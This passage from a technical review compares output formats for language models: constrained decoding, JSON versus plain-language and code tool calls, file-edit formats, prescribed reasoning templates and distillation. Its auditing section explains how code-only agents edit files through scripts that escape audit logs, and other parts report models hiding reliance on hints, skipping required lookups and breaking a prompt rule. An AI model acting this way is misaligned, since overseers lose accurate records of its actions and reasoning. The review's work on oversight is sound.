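Both methods keep the model's working in a form that people can read, but neither checks it for errors. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate their method with a puzzle about dancers who swap partners. The model correctly concludes that Bob ends up with Helga and puts the right option in valid JSON. In the reasoning above the JSON, however, it gives both Bob and Eve the wrong partner after the second swap, errors that no grammar would catch. A later swap happens to correct Bob's partner.

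Training could reduce the need for such repairs. *The Hidden Cost of Structure* (Schall and de Melo, 2025) suggests that current instruction tuning, which teaches models to follow requests, may weaken their ability to produce structured output. It recommends including structural constraints in training, as *GrammarRL* later did.

### Where the mask improves the contents

Enforcement helps most when the task needs little reasoning but the format is difficult. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as copying the details of a receipt into JSON. With enforcement, Llama 3.2 1B's average score for correct contents rose from 0.771 to 0.986, above the 0.777 that the 3-billion-parameter version scored without it. Two other models wrote prices as text instead of numbers in the receipt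 task and scored zero on it. They scored full marks once the grammar allowed only numbers there. With only one output per task, though, a single task can change a model's average by about 0.07.

Reddy and colleagues asked models to translate English arguments into logic formulas, written in a strict notation for a theorem prover. No model got more than 1% right with prompts alone, but they got between 15% and 23% right when the notation was enforced. In Banerjee and colleagues' version of the task, the grammar allowed comments, so the models could reason inside the constrained output. Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.0% in free text, 39.4% with the grammar enforced throughout and 46.3% with CRANE.

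A grammar can also be too strict. *Language Models Need Some Space* (PLDI 2026) reports that constraints on code can stop models from writing working programs. Some decoders reject valid programs along with invalid ones, which pushes the model away from the code it would normally write.

In tool calls, blocking invalid tokens corrects the format but does little to correct the contents. Verma tested three models on single calls from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which checks whether a call names the right function and arguments. For Qwen3-8B, blocking invalid tokens raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100% and the share of correct calls from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B already wrote only valid calls, and their accuracy stayed at about 55%. When none of the available functions suited the request, Mistral called one anyway more than half the time.

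A validator would miss two failures on Chavan's tasks. One request required a web search followed by an email. Qwen3-0.6B produced only the search, with or without enforcement, and the schema accepted this because it required at least one call. Llama 3.2 1B produced both calls with every parameter filled in and received full marks, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

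## Tool calls and file edits: JSON, plain language and code as formats for an agent's actions

Agents usually write their tool calls in JSON, but they can also choose tools in plain language or call them from a short program. Coding agents also have several ways to describe a change to a file. Some of these formats scored far higher than others in tests, but the tests often changed other things besides the format.

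### One request in three formats

Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, tested models on messages to a chatbot at a fictional music venue. In one message, a customer asks where on the website to buy balcony tickets and wants to check on a ticket bought last week. The chatbot has seven tools and needs two of them. In JSON, the calls might look like this:

```json
[
  {"name": "check_website_information", "arguments": {}},
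  {"name": "check_past_purchases", "arguments": {}}
]
```

In the plain-language format, the model writes down its thinking and then gives a verdict on every tool:

```
Thinking: The customer asks about buying tickets and about an earlier order.
Recap of previous conversation -- NO
Website information -- YES
Recent social media posts -- NO
Available discounts -- NO
List of upcoming events -- NO
Past Purchases -- YES
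Talk to a Human -- NO
Assessment finished.
```

A simple program finds the lines marked YES and runs those tools. In code, the same choice takes two lines:

```python
check_website_information()
check_past_purchases()
```

The tool names and the layout of the list come from the study, and the rest is invented. The JSON and the code include only the tools the model chose, while the list also includes five rejections. Code offers little advantage here, but it helps when one call depends on another or the agent has to repeat a call many times.

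### A verdict on every tool

Johnson and colleagues gave ten models 32 messages, half for the music venue and half for a mental health chatbot. In both formats, JSON calls and the list, each model answered every message five times under each of two versions of the prompt. An answer counted as correct only if it selected exactly the right tools. The models averaged 69.1% with JSON calls and 87.5% with the list. Open-weight models gained more, rising from 58.7% to 84.8%, while closed models rose from 79.6% to 90.2%.

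Neither prompt asked for a reply to the customer, so these results can't be explained by separating the choice of tools from writing the reply, which Johnson and colleagues credit with part of the gain. Both prompts gave the model room to think, since the JSON prompt also told it to write its thoughts before calling any tool. A model can skip that instruction more easily when the interface accepts a call with no text before it, but Johnson and colleagues do not report how often the model did so.

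The compulsory verdicts are a more plausible cause. A model that writes JSON can overlook a tool and leave it out, whereas the list requires a YES or NO beside each name. Messages that required several tools failed more often with JSON, which fits this explanation. But a JSON schema could also require a true-or-false field for every tool, and the study did not test that version.

The prompts also set different thresholds. The plain-language prompt told the model to answer YES if a topic had come up or was relevant. The JSON prompt told it to call functions only for topics that were "clearly mentioned", but the answer key often included calls for topics that were only implied. When one customer complains about the price of lawn seats and wishes there were some way to pay less, the key includes the discounts tool, although the customer never mentions a discount. In a message to the mental health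 chatbot, someone describes staring at the limbs of a tree and seeing no future. The key rightly includes a safety call, but a model that took the JSON prompt literally might not make one.

One version of the JSON prompt also mistakenly gave the tool for recalling earlier conversations the website tool's description. This can't account for the whole difference, because the list's advantage was larger with the original prompts (21.2 points) than with the reworded ones that contained the mistake (15.4 points).

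The list also used 47% fewer input tokens, partly because the researchers sent the tool descriptions twice in the JSON setup, once in the system prompt and again through the model's interface.

None of the tools took any arguments, and each test was a single message. A list of yes-or-no verdicts is enough for such tasks, but it can't hold arguments such as a date or an order number. The results therefore don't cover arguments, the part of a tool call for which developers most need a schema.

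### The replication

Somma, Plante and Premji (2026), in *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools*, repeated the test with new software and 14 models. They published in July 2026 but ran the trials in January and February. The list again scored higher on average, 62.3% to 47.4%, and did better on 11 of the 14 models. But the results are less consistent for the seven models that both studies tested with both the list and JSON.

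| Accuracy (%) | JSON, 2025 | List, 2025 | JSON, 2026 | List, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86 | 92 | 80 | 82 |
| GPT-5 nano | 72 | 82 | 59 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83 | 95 | 82 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72 | 87 | 80 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 94 | 19 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 78 | 95 | 70 | 90 |
| Kimi K2 | 40 | 90 | 68 | 67 |

The average gain on these seven models fell from about 17 points to 8. Kimi K2's 50-point gain, the largest in the original study, disappeared. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from a 12-point gain to a 34-point loss, although the replication has only partial data for it. Somma and colleagues attribute the smaller overall gain partly to adding frontier models trained heavily for tool calls, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Johnson and colleagues had also tested both models and found gains.

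The way the replication counted failures also affects the gap. Johnson and colleagues retried requests that ended in an error. Somma and colleagues scored a whole condition as 0% if at least 70 of its 80 trials failed. They recorded 755 errors with JSON and 51 with the list. Two models, Mistral 7B and a version of Qwen3, produced 627 of the JSON errors and scored zero throughout. Mistral 7B had no built-in support for tool calls, so its zero shows only that it lacked the feature. Without these two models, JSON averages 55.5% and the list 64.9%, and the gap shrinks from 14.9 points to 9.4.

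Claude Sonnet 4's JSON score is harder to explain, since it fell from 85% to 19% with no recorded errors. Somma and colleagues suggest that the cause may be how the software connected to the model. All their runs went through Sage.is AI-UI, a platform they work on. If it mishandled some models' tool calls, that would have lowered only the JSON scores. Leaving out Claude as well reduces the gap to 6.2 points.

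A plain-language checklist may well help some models choose tools, but neither study shows how much of the gain comes from dropping JSON. Both studies tested only models from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how current models would perform.

### When the model must call a tool

Fan's test of forced tool calls isolates a different problem, the loss of reasoning before the call. GPT-4o-mini's score on hard maths problems fell from 60% to 10% when it had to answer through a tool call. The calls had a median length of 328 tokens, compared with 752 for the free-text answers, so the arguments must have contained more than a number. Fan does not give the order of the arguments, so the answer may have come before any working.

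When Fan made the tool call optional, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy returned to 57%, but it used the tool on only 8 of the 100 problems, so software that needed a call would rarely have received one. GPT-4o handled the option better, writing both text and a call in 70 of 100 responses and scoring 57%, about the same as its 56% in free text.

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88% when it could write text before calling the tool and 87% when it answered in free text. Fan also tried splitting the reasoning and the tool call across two rounds, and all three models stayed within 5 points of their free-text scores. Writing arguments in JSON lowered scores little as long as the model could reason first.

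### Tools as functions in a program

In programmatic tool calling, the developer presents each tool as a Python function, and the model writes a script that calls the functions it needs instead of writing a separate JSON object for each call. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with JSON calls on 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI, using 309 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. These tasks required correct arguments, unlike the yes-or-no tests.

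Code matched or beat JSON on 11 of the 14 models, including all five from Anthropic. But code's average over all 14 was slightly lower, at 77.0% against 78.6% for JSON, because three OpenAI models did very badly with it.

| Accuracy (%) | JSON | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5 | 86.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.5 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.3 | 55.0 |
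| GPT-4.1 | 81.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o | 81.9 | 55.0 |

The three models at the bottom of the table wrote line breaks in their scripts as the two characters `\n` instead of real new lines, so any script longer than one line crashed. The models passed their scripts as an argument to another tool, which ran them. If that argument was sent as JSON, as tool arguments usually are, the models may have encoded the line breaks twice. Part of the apparent performance loss from using code would then come from putting the code inside JSON.

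Patel and colleagues conclude that newer generations handle code better. However, GPT-5.4 mini had the problem, while the older GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano did not. The gains for GPT-5.6 are also large in large part because its JSON scores were weak. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.8% with code, only slightly more than the 81.9% that the much older GPT-4o scored with JSON. The JSON prompt told the models to write no extra prose, which may have removed reasoning that some of them needed.

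A separate test placed the relevant tools among unrelated ones, for a total of 128 tools. JSON was still more accurate than code, by 81% to 78%, but its lead had shrunk from about 11 points. JSON accuracy fell by 2.3 points on average, and code accuracy rose by 5.5. Patel and colleagues present these changes as a sign of robustness.

### Fewer turns or a better format?

Code had its largest advantage over JSON, 18.8 points, on chains of 12 or more calls in which each call depends on the one before. Those chains made up no more than 17 of the 52 tasks. Over all 52, JSON averaged 87.9% and code 85.3%. Without GPT-4.1, many of whose scripts crashed, JSON averaged 87.1% and code 88.8%.

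A short chain from the test shows what the comparison measures. The model has to find the circumference of a circle with radius 7, and then the perimeter of a square whose sides have that length. A condensed version of the script looks like this:

```python
geometry_circumference(radius=7)
side = 2 * math.pi * 7
geometry_square_perimeter(side=side)
```

The benchmark's functions return only the arguments they receive, so the script ignores the first call's result and calculates the circumference in Python. With JSON, the model makes the first call, waits for the result and makes the second call in a new turn. If the JSON calls also returned only their arguments, the model had to calculate the circumference, 43.98, without Python.

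The 18.8-point gap therefore reflects at least three differences: the format, the number of turns and access to a calculator. Patel and colleagues attribute the gap to the extra turns. To test that, they could have given the JSON version a calculator and working functions, or limited the code version to one call per script.

With real tools, a single script can still save time because it can pass one call's result straight to the next. It can also save the model from repeating itself. When a task required many independent calls, Claude Sonnet 5 made all of them in JSON when there were up to 70, but never when there were 100. In code, where it could write a loop, it completed all 100. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 calls in JSON, so the limit isn't inherent to the format.

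Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, came closer to isolating the effect of the choice of tools. They tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, on 93 computing problems and 100 repairs to existing software projects. Each agent attempted every task three times with each of three toolsets: its normal tools, a command line without editing tools, and a single tool that runs code.

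In every comparison between the code-only version and its cheapest rival, pass rates differed by less than 3 points. The costs differed more.

| Code-only version against its cheapest rival | Change in pass rate (points) | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, computing | 0.0 | −24.6% |
| Codex, computing | +2.5 | −6.7% |
| Claude Code, repairs | −1.7 | +14.4% |
| Codex, repairs | +0.3 | −19.9% |

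Only the savings of 24.6% and 19.9% were statistically significant. On repairs, Codex called the model about 18 times per task with either set of tools, so it did not save money by taking fewer turns. With code only, it made fewer tool calls, 17.1 instead of 22.9, because one script could do several lookups. Its scripts also printed less text for the model to read. The longest 1% of tool outputs were at least about 40,000 characters long with the normal tools and about 17,000 with code only.

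Claude Code, by contrast, produced 40% more output on repairs when it could only run code, because it had to write each file edit as a Python script. Most of the extra output came from tasks that at least one of the agent's three versions failed. On tasks that all three solved, the difference was 4%.

These results suggest that for capable agents on long tasks, the format of the tools affects cost more than success. All three versions could run code, so the results don't compare agents with and without that ability. Codex was told in a prompt not to use its usual editing tool but wasn't technically blocked from using it, though it broke the rule only a handful of times.

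### Describing a change to a file

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) explains that when a model writes code inside JSON, it has to escape every quotation mark, backslash and line break with an extra character, and that mistakes become more likely over hundreds of lines. OpenAI therefore added tools that accept plain text. Despite this risk, GPT-5 scored about the same with JSON as with the plain-text tools on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs.

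The way an agent specifies an edit has had larger effects. Suppose a function returns `total` and should return `total + tax`. A patch shows the removed and added lines, usually with some of the surrounding code:

```
 def price(total, tax):
-    return total
+    return total + tax
```

A replacement tool asks for the exact old text and the new text:

```json
{
  "old": "    return total",
  "new": "    return total + tax"
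}
```

A format called hashline labels every line when the agent reads the file. The label contains the line number and a short code computed from the line's contents:

```
1:7c|def price(total, tax):
2:b4|    return total
```

To make the edit, the agent specifies line `2:b4` and the new text. It doesn't need to copy the old line. If the line has changed since the agent read it, the code should no longer match, in which case the software rejects the edit.

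In February 2026, Can Bölük (@_can1357) compared these three formats on 16 models in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*. Bölük introduced small bugs, such as a flipped condition, into files from React, a JavaScript project, and asked the models to fix them. Each model attempted the 180 tasks three times per format.

Patches did worst for nearly every model. Grok Code Fast 1 fixed 6.7% of the bugs with patches and 68.3% with hashline. About half of Grok 4's patches failed to apply. Bölük points out that the patch format was OpenAI's own and that other companies' models may not have learned it. Many of the failures therefore reflect unfamiliar syntax more than the models' ability to find a bug.

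The gap between hashline and replacement is smaller. Hashline matched or beat replacement for most models, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 78.3% with hashline, 5 points above the best alternative. Bölük designed hashline and maintains the agent that uses it. The scoring compared each result with the original file, so a working fix that differed from that file could count as a failure.

In an independent rerun, *Hashline vs Replace*, nwyin tested three models on 20 tasks in each of three programming languages and did not find the same advantage.

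| Tasks solved (%), replacement → hashline | Python | TypeScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 → 70 | 80 → 85 | 95 → 90 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 90 → 85 | 85 → 85 | 85 → 90 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65 → 50 | 75 → 70 | 45 → 55 |

All three models scored lower with hashline in Python, but each task is worth 5 points, so most of the differences are only one or two tasks. The hashline results also came from earlier runs. nwyin suggests that Bölük's agent benefited from a tool that reports code errors, which gave the models a chance to fix them. The rerun left out patches, so it doesn't test Bölük's finding that they did worst.

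The rerun also casts doubt on one of Bölük's explanations, that replacement fails when a model doesn't reproduce spaces and indentation exactly. Of the 20 failed edits that nwyin examined, only one had a spacing error. In about 11, the model tried to replace text that wasn't in the file, and in about 8 it had copied line numbers into the text to be replaced.

### Training does not rescue every format

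A model might do badly with an edit format only because it has seen few examples of it. Bölük quotes results from the coding assistant Aider that show how much performance with a format can vary by model. Changing the format raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 26% to 59%, but GPT-3.5 scored only 19% with the better format because it often wrote invalid edits.

In *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of practice by fine-tuning a separate copy of a model on each format. The table shows the share of editing tasks that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved on its first attempt, averaged over five task sets.

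| Format the model was trained on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite the whole file | 57.1% |
| Patch located by line numbers | 33.2% |
| The same, with line numbers shown in the file | 37.7% |
| Patch located by surrounding text | 54.4% |
| Rewrite whole functions | 57.3% |

Patches with line numbers lost about 24 points even after training, and showing the model the line numbers recovered less than 5 of those points. These patches have to state where each change starts and how many lines it covers, and the model often got these numbers wrong. Locating the change by its surrounding text removed most of the loss. Rewriting whole functions removed all of it, perhaps because a complete function looks more like the code the model learned from than a few separate lines do.

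A function can be longer than the change inside it, and many small changes can make an edit longer than the file. Cheng and colleagues therefore also trained models to choose the shorter of an edit and a full rewrite. With function rewrites as the edit format, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 58.0%, so redesigning the format recovered performance that training alone had not. On tasks with long files, the method cut both time and cost by more than 30% compared with always rewriting the file.

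### What an auditor can check

A JSON call gives an auditor a tool name and typed arguments. Software can check these, block the call or ask a person to approve it before it runs. But a call can pass such a check and still contain the wrong value, as with the half-hour meeting that a model booked for three hours. The call also comes with no reason for the choice unless the model writes one beforehand.

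The plain-language list records decisions that JSON leaves out. If the mental health chatbot fails to make a safety call, the JSON record is empty, and an auditor can't tell whether the model rejected the call or never considered it. In the list, the line "Safety Call -- NO" makes such cases easy to find and count. The line doesn't prove that the model considered the call, since the model has to write a verdict either way.

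A script can show how the calls fit together, but an auditor has to read it closely. In the circle example, both function calls are correct, but the model supplied its own formula instead of using the first call's result in the second. A quick reader might miss this. The script alone also may not show which calls ran if it contains loops or conditions. In Patel and colleagues' tests, some models answered questions about the countries with the largest populations from memory instead of looking up the figures. Their answers were right, so an auditor would have needed a record of the calls to see that they had skipped the lookups.

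Code can also bypass the records that an auditor relies on. In one set of Codex runs, Yang and colleagues counted 344 file-change events with the normal tools and 4 with code only. The agent was still editing files, but through scripts that did not register as edits. A developer can recover the edits by comparing the files before and after, whichever format the agent used. That comparison won't show a script's other actions, such as sending data to another server, so the developer also needs a log of what ran.

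## Prescribed reasoning steps: when a template helps, when it hurts, and what distillation carries over

Developers can also tell a model which reasoning steps to write and what each must state. Such a template needs no special syntax, and it can lower accuracy even without JSON, as the prose version of Fan's long form did. In other tests, prescribed steps raised accuracy or made the answer depend more on the written reasoning.

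### One question in parts

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of answering questions such as whether the bands The Shins and Paramore formed in that order. In the first, ordinary chain of thought, the model chooses its own steps. In the second, chain-of-thought decomposition, the model still writes one continuous response, but as a series of subquestions and answers, such as "When did The Shins form?" (1996) and "When did Paramore form?" (2004).

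Factored decomposition has the model answer each subquestion in a fresh context that omits the original question. The model lists its subquestions, answers those that don't depend on others, rewrites the rest using those answers, and repeats until it has enough information. A final call gives it the original question and all the collected answers.

The researchers, nearly all at Anthropic, tested a model with the same base as Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. They measured faithfulness indirectly, by how much the answer depended on the written reasoning. In one test, they inserted a mistake into a step, let the model continue, and counted how often the final answer changed. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. The model never mentioned the suggestion in the reasoning they examined, so a drop in accuracy meant something outside the written reasoning had influenced the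 answer.

| | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one response | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

The model scored 79.7% when it saw worked examples but wrote no reasoning, so factored decomposition kept only about 2 of the 6 points that a chain of thought added. Some of the loss probably came from subquestions that made no sense on their own. The model sometimes wrote one, got no answer, and asked it again without fixing it.

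Decomposing a question within one response barely reduced accuracy, but the evidence on faithfulness is mixed. Mistakes inserted into the reasoning changed the model's answers three times as often as they did with a chain of thought, but a wrong suggestion from the user also misled the model more. Answering each subquestion in a fresh context protects against suggestions more directly, because the subquestion can leave out the user's opinion. The mistake test also can't distinguish a model that notices and corrects the mistake from one that ignores its reasoning, since both keep their original answers.

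These figures describe one model from 2023, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not know whether training could remove the trade-off. Later results don't suggest a general trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness. *RFEval* (2026) gave models reasoning that argued for a wrong answer and checked whether they followed it. After accounting for differences between models and between tasks, the researchers found no relationship between accuracy and faithfulness (correlation 0.09, 95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.31). Faithfulness also remains a problem in better models. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that when reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning rely on a hint, they mention it less than 20% of the time.

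### A certificate for two patches

In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) raised accuracy with a much more detailed template. They gave agents pairs of patches for the same software bug and asked whether a project's tests would give the same results with either patch. The agents could search and read the project's files but not run its code. One prompt let the agents reason freely, while the other required a certificate that stated what each patch changes, traced what each test would do, and derived a conclusion. To call the patches different, the agent also had to name a test whose result would differ.

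One pair came from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to print a year before 1000 as two digits, such as 76 for 476.

```python
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]    # patch 1
return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)       # patch 2
```

Reasoning freely, the agent took `format()` for Python's built-in function, worked out that both lines give 76, and called the patches equivalent. With the template, it looked the function up. Condensed and reworded, its certificate reads:

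```
PREMISES
  Patch 1 pads the year to four digits with format(), then keeps two.
  Patch 2 takes the remainder after dividing by 100, then pads it.
  The new test prints a year before 1000.

TRACE
  Patch 1: this file has its own format() at line 340, which Python
           finds before the built-in one. It needs a date but gets
           the number 476, so it raises an error. Test: FAIL
  Patch 2: 476 leaves 76, with no call to format(). Test: PASS

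CONCLUSION
  The test results differ, so the patches are NOT EQUIVALENT.
```

Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 78.2% to 88.8% on 170 pairs chosen to be difficult. Ugare and Chandra also compared agents' patches with correct reference patches, asked questions about code, and had agents find the lines that caused a bug.

| Task | Model | Free reasoning | Template | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
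| Difficult patch pairs | Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 88.8% | 10 → 28 |
| Patch against reference | Opus 4.5 | 87.0% | 93.0% | 20 → 38 |
| Patch against reference | Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 91.5% | 21 → 43 |
| Questions about code | Opus 4.5 | 78.3% | 87.0% | 11 → 20 |
| Questions about code | Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2% | 84.8% | 18 → 25 |
| Finding a bug, five guesses | Opus 4.5 | 43.3% | 47.8% | not reported |
| Finding a bug, five guesses | Sonnet 4.5 | 31.1% | 30.0% | not reported |

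The last four rows come from small samples of 15 questions about code and 90 bugs, so Opus's gain on bugs is a difference of only four bugs.

The Django pair is a good illustration, but the gain it shows is not typical. Accuracy rose by about 4 points on pairs that differed, from 78.6% to 82.9%, and by 15 points on equivalent pairs, from 78.0% to 93.0%. The template seems to have been better at preventing false alarms than at finding hidden differences. Missed hidden differences still made up about half of the 19 remaining errors.

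### Extra steps or better steps?

The template nearly tripled the number of steps on the difficult pairs, but nobody ran a control in which a free-reasoning agent had to take as many steps. Other results provide some evidence about the effect of extra steps. Opus scored 86.0% when it compared patches with a reference in a single call, without exploring. Exploring freely for about 20 steps raised its score to only 87.0%. The template added another 18 steps and 6 points. So more exploration did little for Opus until the prompt specified what it had to establish. Sonnet gained more from free exploration, rising from 80.0% to 84.5%.

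A smaller bug-finding test put all the relevant code in the prompt, so the model did no exploration. The template still raised the share of bugs found in five guesses from 55.6% to 63.9%. However, that gain is only three or four bugs, and the model probably wrote more text to fill in the template.

Extra steps also don't guarantee a gain. With the template, Sonnet took about eight more steps per code question but improved by less than a point. It already explored more than Opus without the template, so it may have been making fewer of the hasty guesses that the template prevents. The template probably did more than lengthen the work, but how much more is unknown. A plain instruction to look up every function before judging it might have had much of the same effect.

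Ugare and Chandra call the template a certificate because, they argue, it prevents the agent from skipping cases or making unsupported claims. Nothing enforces this, since the template is only text in the prompt. In some of the remaining errors, the agent guessed what a function did instead of tracing it. For one question, it traced five functions carefully but concluded that a check was necessary because it missed that later code already handled the problem.

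The certificates should still save a reviewer time, because they point to a file and line for each claim. But the researchers scored only final answers on the patch pairs, so we don't know how many correct verdicts came with a correct trace. Software could check a more rigid record, such as Ray's typed trace or the one Chang and Chang (2026) propose in *TRACE*, but neither has a published accuracy result.

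### When a template fits the task

Other templates have lowered accuracy. In *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover*, Gunasekara and Ratnayake (2025) had open models write a plan for each problem and follow it, either in JSON or in ordinary language. On competition maths, models using ordinary language did better by up to a relative 18.9%. They did better even when they had no worked examples and the models using JSON had five. The models had a plan in both conditions, so the JSON probably caused the difference.

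*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) added restrictive rules to a step-by-step prompt and tested three generations of models on grade-school maths. Whether the rules helped also depended on how capable the model was.

The successful code template required work that the agent tended to skip and could change the answer, such as reading a function's definition. A model can usually do without much of what Fan's maths form required, such as the difficulty rating. The code agents also had room for the extra work. They could take up to 100 steps and used fewer than half on average, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 often ran out of tokens on Fan's form. A template is therefore most likely to improve accuracy when it requires evidence the model would otherwise neglect and the budget allows the model to collect it.

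### What a student learns from its teacher's reasoning

Distillation could in principle train a model to take useful reasoning steps by default. A first question is whether a student model learns more from its teacher's reasoning and actions than from the actions alone. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on 2,322 successful browsing sessions by Gemini 3 Pro and tested it on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum.

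| What the student learned from | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (before distillation) | 31.0% |
| Actions with full reasoning | 41.5% |
| Actions only | 33.6% |
| Actions with reasoning cut to 500 characters | 31.0% |
| Actions with reasoning cut to 250 characters | 26.8% |

Most of the gain disappeared without the reasoning, and all of it did when the researchers cut each reasoning trace to about half its usual length. They suggest that the student model learned to stop partway through its reasoning. Developers who shorten traces to save money or spare readers should therefore avoid simply cutting them at a fixed length.

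The teacher's reasoning may also have to be visible. When Gemini had a larger thinking budget, the student it taught completed only 24.4% of the tasks. Lù and Reddy suspect that Gemini did more of its reasoning in hidden form and wrote down a summary, which gave the student less to learn from, but they did not test this explanation.

The word "structured" in their title refers to how they generated tasks and filtered the results. The reasoning was free text inside marked blocks, and they did not compare it with any other format. Their results show the value of complete reasoning, but not whether models learn better from a template than from free text.

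### Two comparisons with opposite results

Thaker and Bresler (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation with Structured Chain-of-Thought for Text-to-SQL*, compared free and structured reasoning as training data for turning questions into queries in SQL, the standard database language. GPT-4o produced 1,000 training examples in each style. In one set, it explained its reasoning freely. In the other, it wrote a plan that followed the steps a database would take. To find the most popular film, for example, the plan is to open the table of films, find the highest popularity score, note that film's number, and use it to retrieve the title, year and director. Both sets included only queries that returned the right result.

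Qwen3-4B scored 17.0% before training, 36.9% after training on free explanations and 45.0% after training on plans. A second student, Mistral 7B, scored 25.1% with free explanations and 29.3% with plans. With plans, Qwen wrote fewer queries that referred to nonexistent columns. Free explanations worked better for queries that combine several tables, and slightly better on the hardest questions.

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) reports the opposite result for questions about who worked where and when. It compared student models trained on DeepSeek R1's long, free reasoning with students trained on a two-part template that named the time relation in the question and quoted the relevant fact. R1's reasoning produced the most accurate student for all but one of the models tested, and the template produced the least accurate, behind even summaries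 of R1's reasoning.

People rated the template higher than R1's reasoning. Four groups, totaling 100 participants, each rated one kind of trace out of 5. The template scored 4.86 for helping readers understand why the model reached its conclusion, while R1's reasoning scored 3.31 and was about twice as mentally demanding to read. These ratings measure how easy the traces are to understand, not whether they reflect how the model reached its answer.

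Length may explain why the two studies disagree, since the longer style of reasoning did better in both. The SQL student wrote 362 tokens per query with structured plans and 99 with free explanations. In the question-answering study, the template took about 45 tokens and R1's reasoning was longer. Neither study compared a template with free reasoning of the same length, so neither isolates the effect of structure.

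A third comparison may have been biased in a different way. *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning* (2025) fine-tuned small models on structured and unstructured solutions to the same problems. The models trained on structured solutions did better when responses were limited to 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. But in a related test on DeepSeek-R1, structured reasoning cut the average length of maths responses from 2,945 tokens to 1,577. If it also shortened the small models' responses, the token limits would have favoured the models trained on structured solutions.

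### Right answers from wrong steps

A student model can also benefit from its training traces without learning to reason correctly. Bhambri and colleagues trained some students on templates that named the wrong relation and quoted an irrelevant fact, always followed by the right answer. On questions about employers, Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.9% after this training, compared with 52.9% after training on correct templates and 60.3% on answers alone. The advantage did not hold on another set of questions, where correct templates did better for both small models, and with Llama 3.1 8B they scored 82.0%, compared with 79.3% for incorrect ones.

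One question asked who else employed Morus Hasratyan while he worked at Haigazian University in 1965–66. A student model trained on incorrect templates quoted an irrelevant line about a job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959, then gave the correct answer, the History Museum of Armenia. Anyone reading that trace would get a false idea of why the answer was right.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when all the training traces are correct. It used artificial word problems for which a program can identify the quantities each step should use. Numbers wrap around after 22, so 23 counts as 0. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine), and each salt marsh has 21 manatees, 3 more than the number of ilea in each manatee. Each manatee also has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees.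 The model has to work out how many organs the marsh has.

```
ileum = 18
manatees = 3 + 18 = 21
glands = manatees = 21
organs per manatee = glands + ileum = 21 + 18 = 16
organs in the marsh = manatees × organs per manatee = 21 × 16 = 14
```

Suppose the fourth line instead added the number of manatees to the number of ilea. The sum would still be 16, because there are 21 manatees and 21 glands, so the final answer would be right. But the step would make no sense, and the checking program would reject it.

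The researchers trained small models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations and then tested them on longer ones. The table shows the share of correct answers. A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Valid, with the first 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
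| Valid, with the first 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Taken from a different problem | 81.7% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Valid traces clearly helped with unfamiliar, longer problems. But the share of correct answers that came with invalid traces rose with problem length, from 0.5% at 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. At 23 operations, about half of those invalid traces had a fault that a program could find without seeing the problem, usually text that it could not parse. The rest looked sound and had correct arithmetic. Their mistake was nearly always a step that used the wrong quantities, which could be found only by comparing the trace with the problem.

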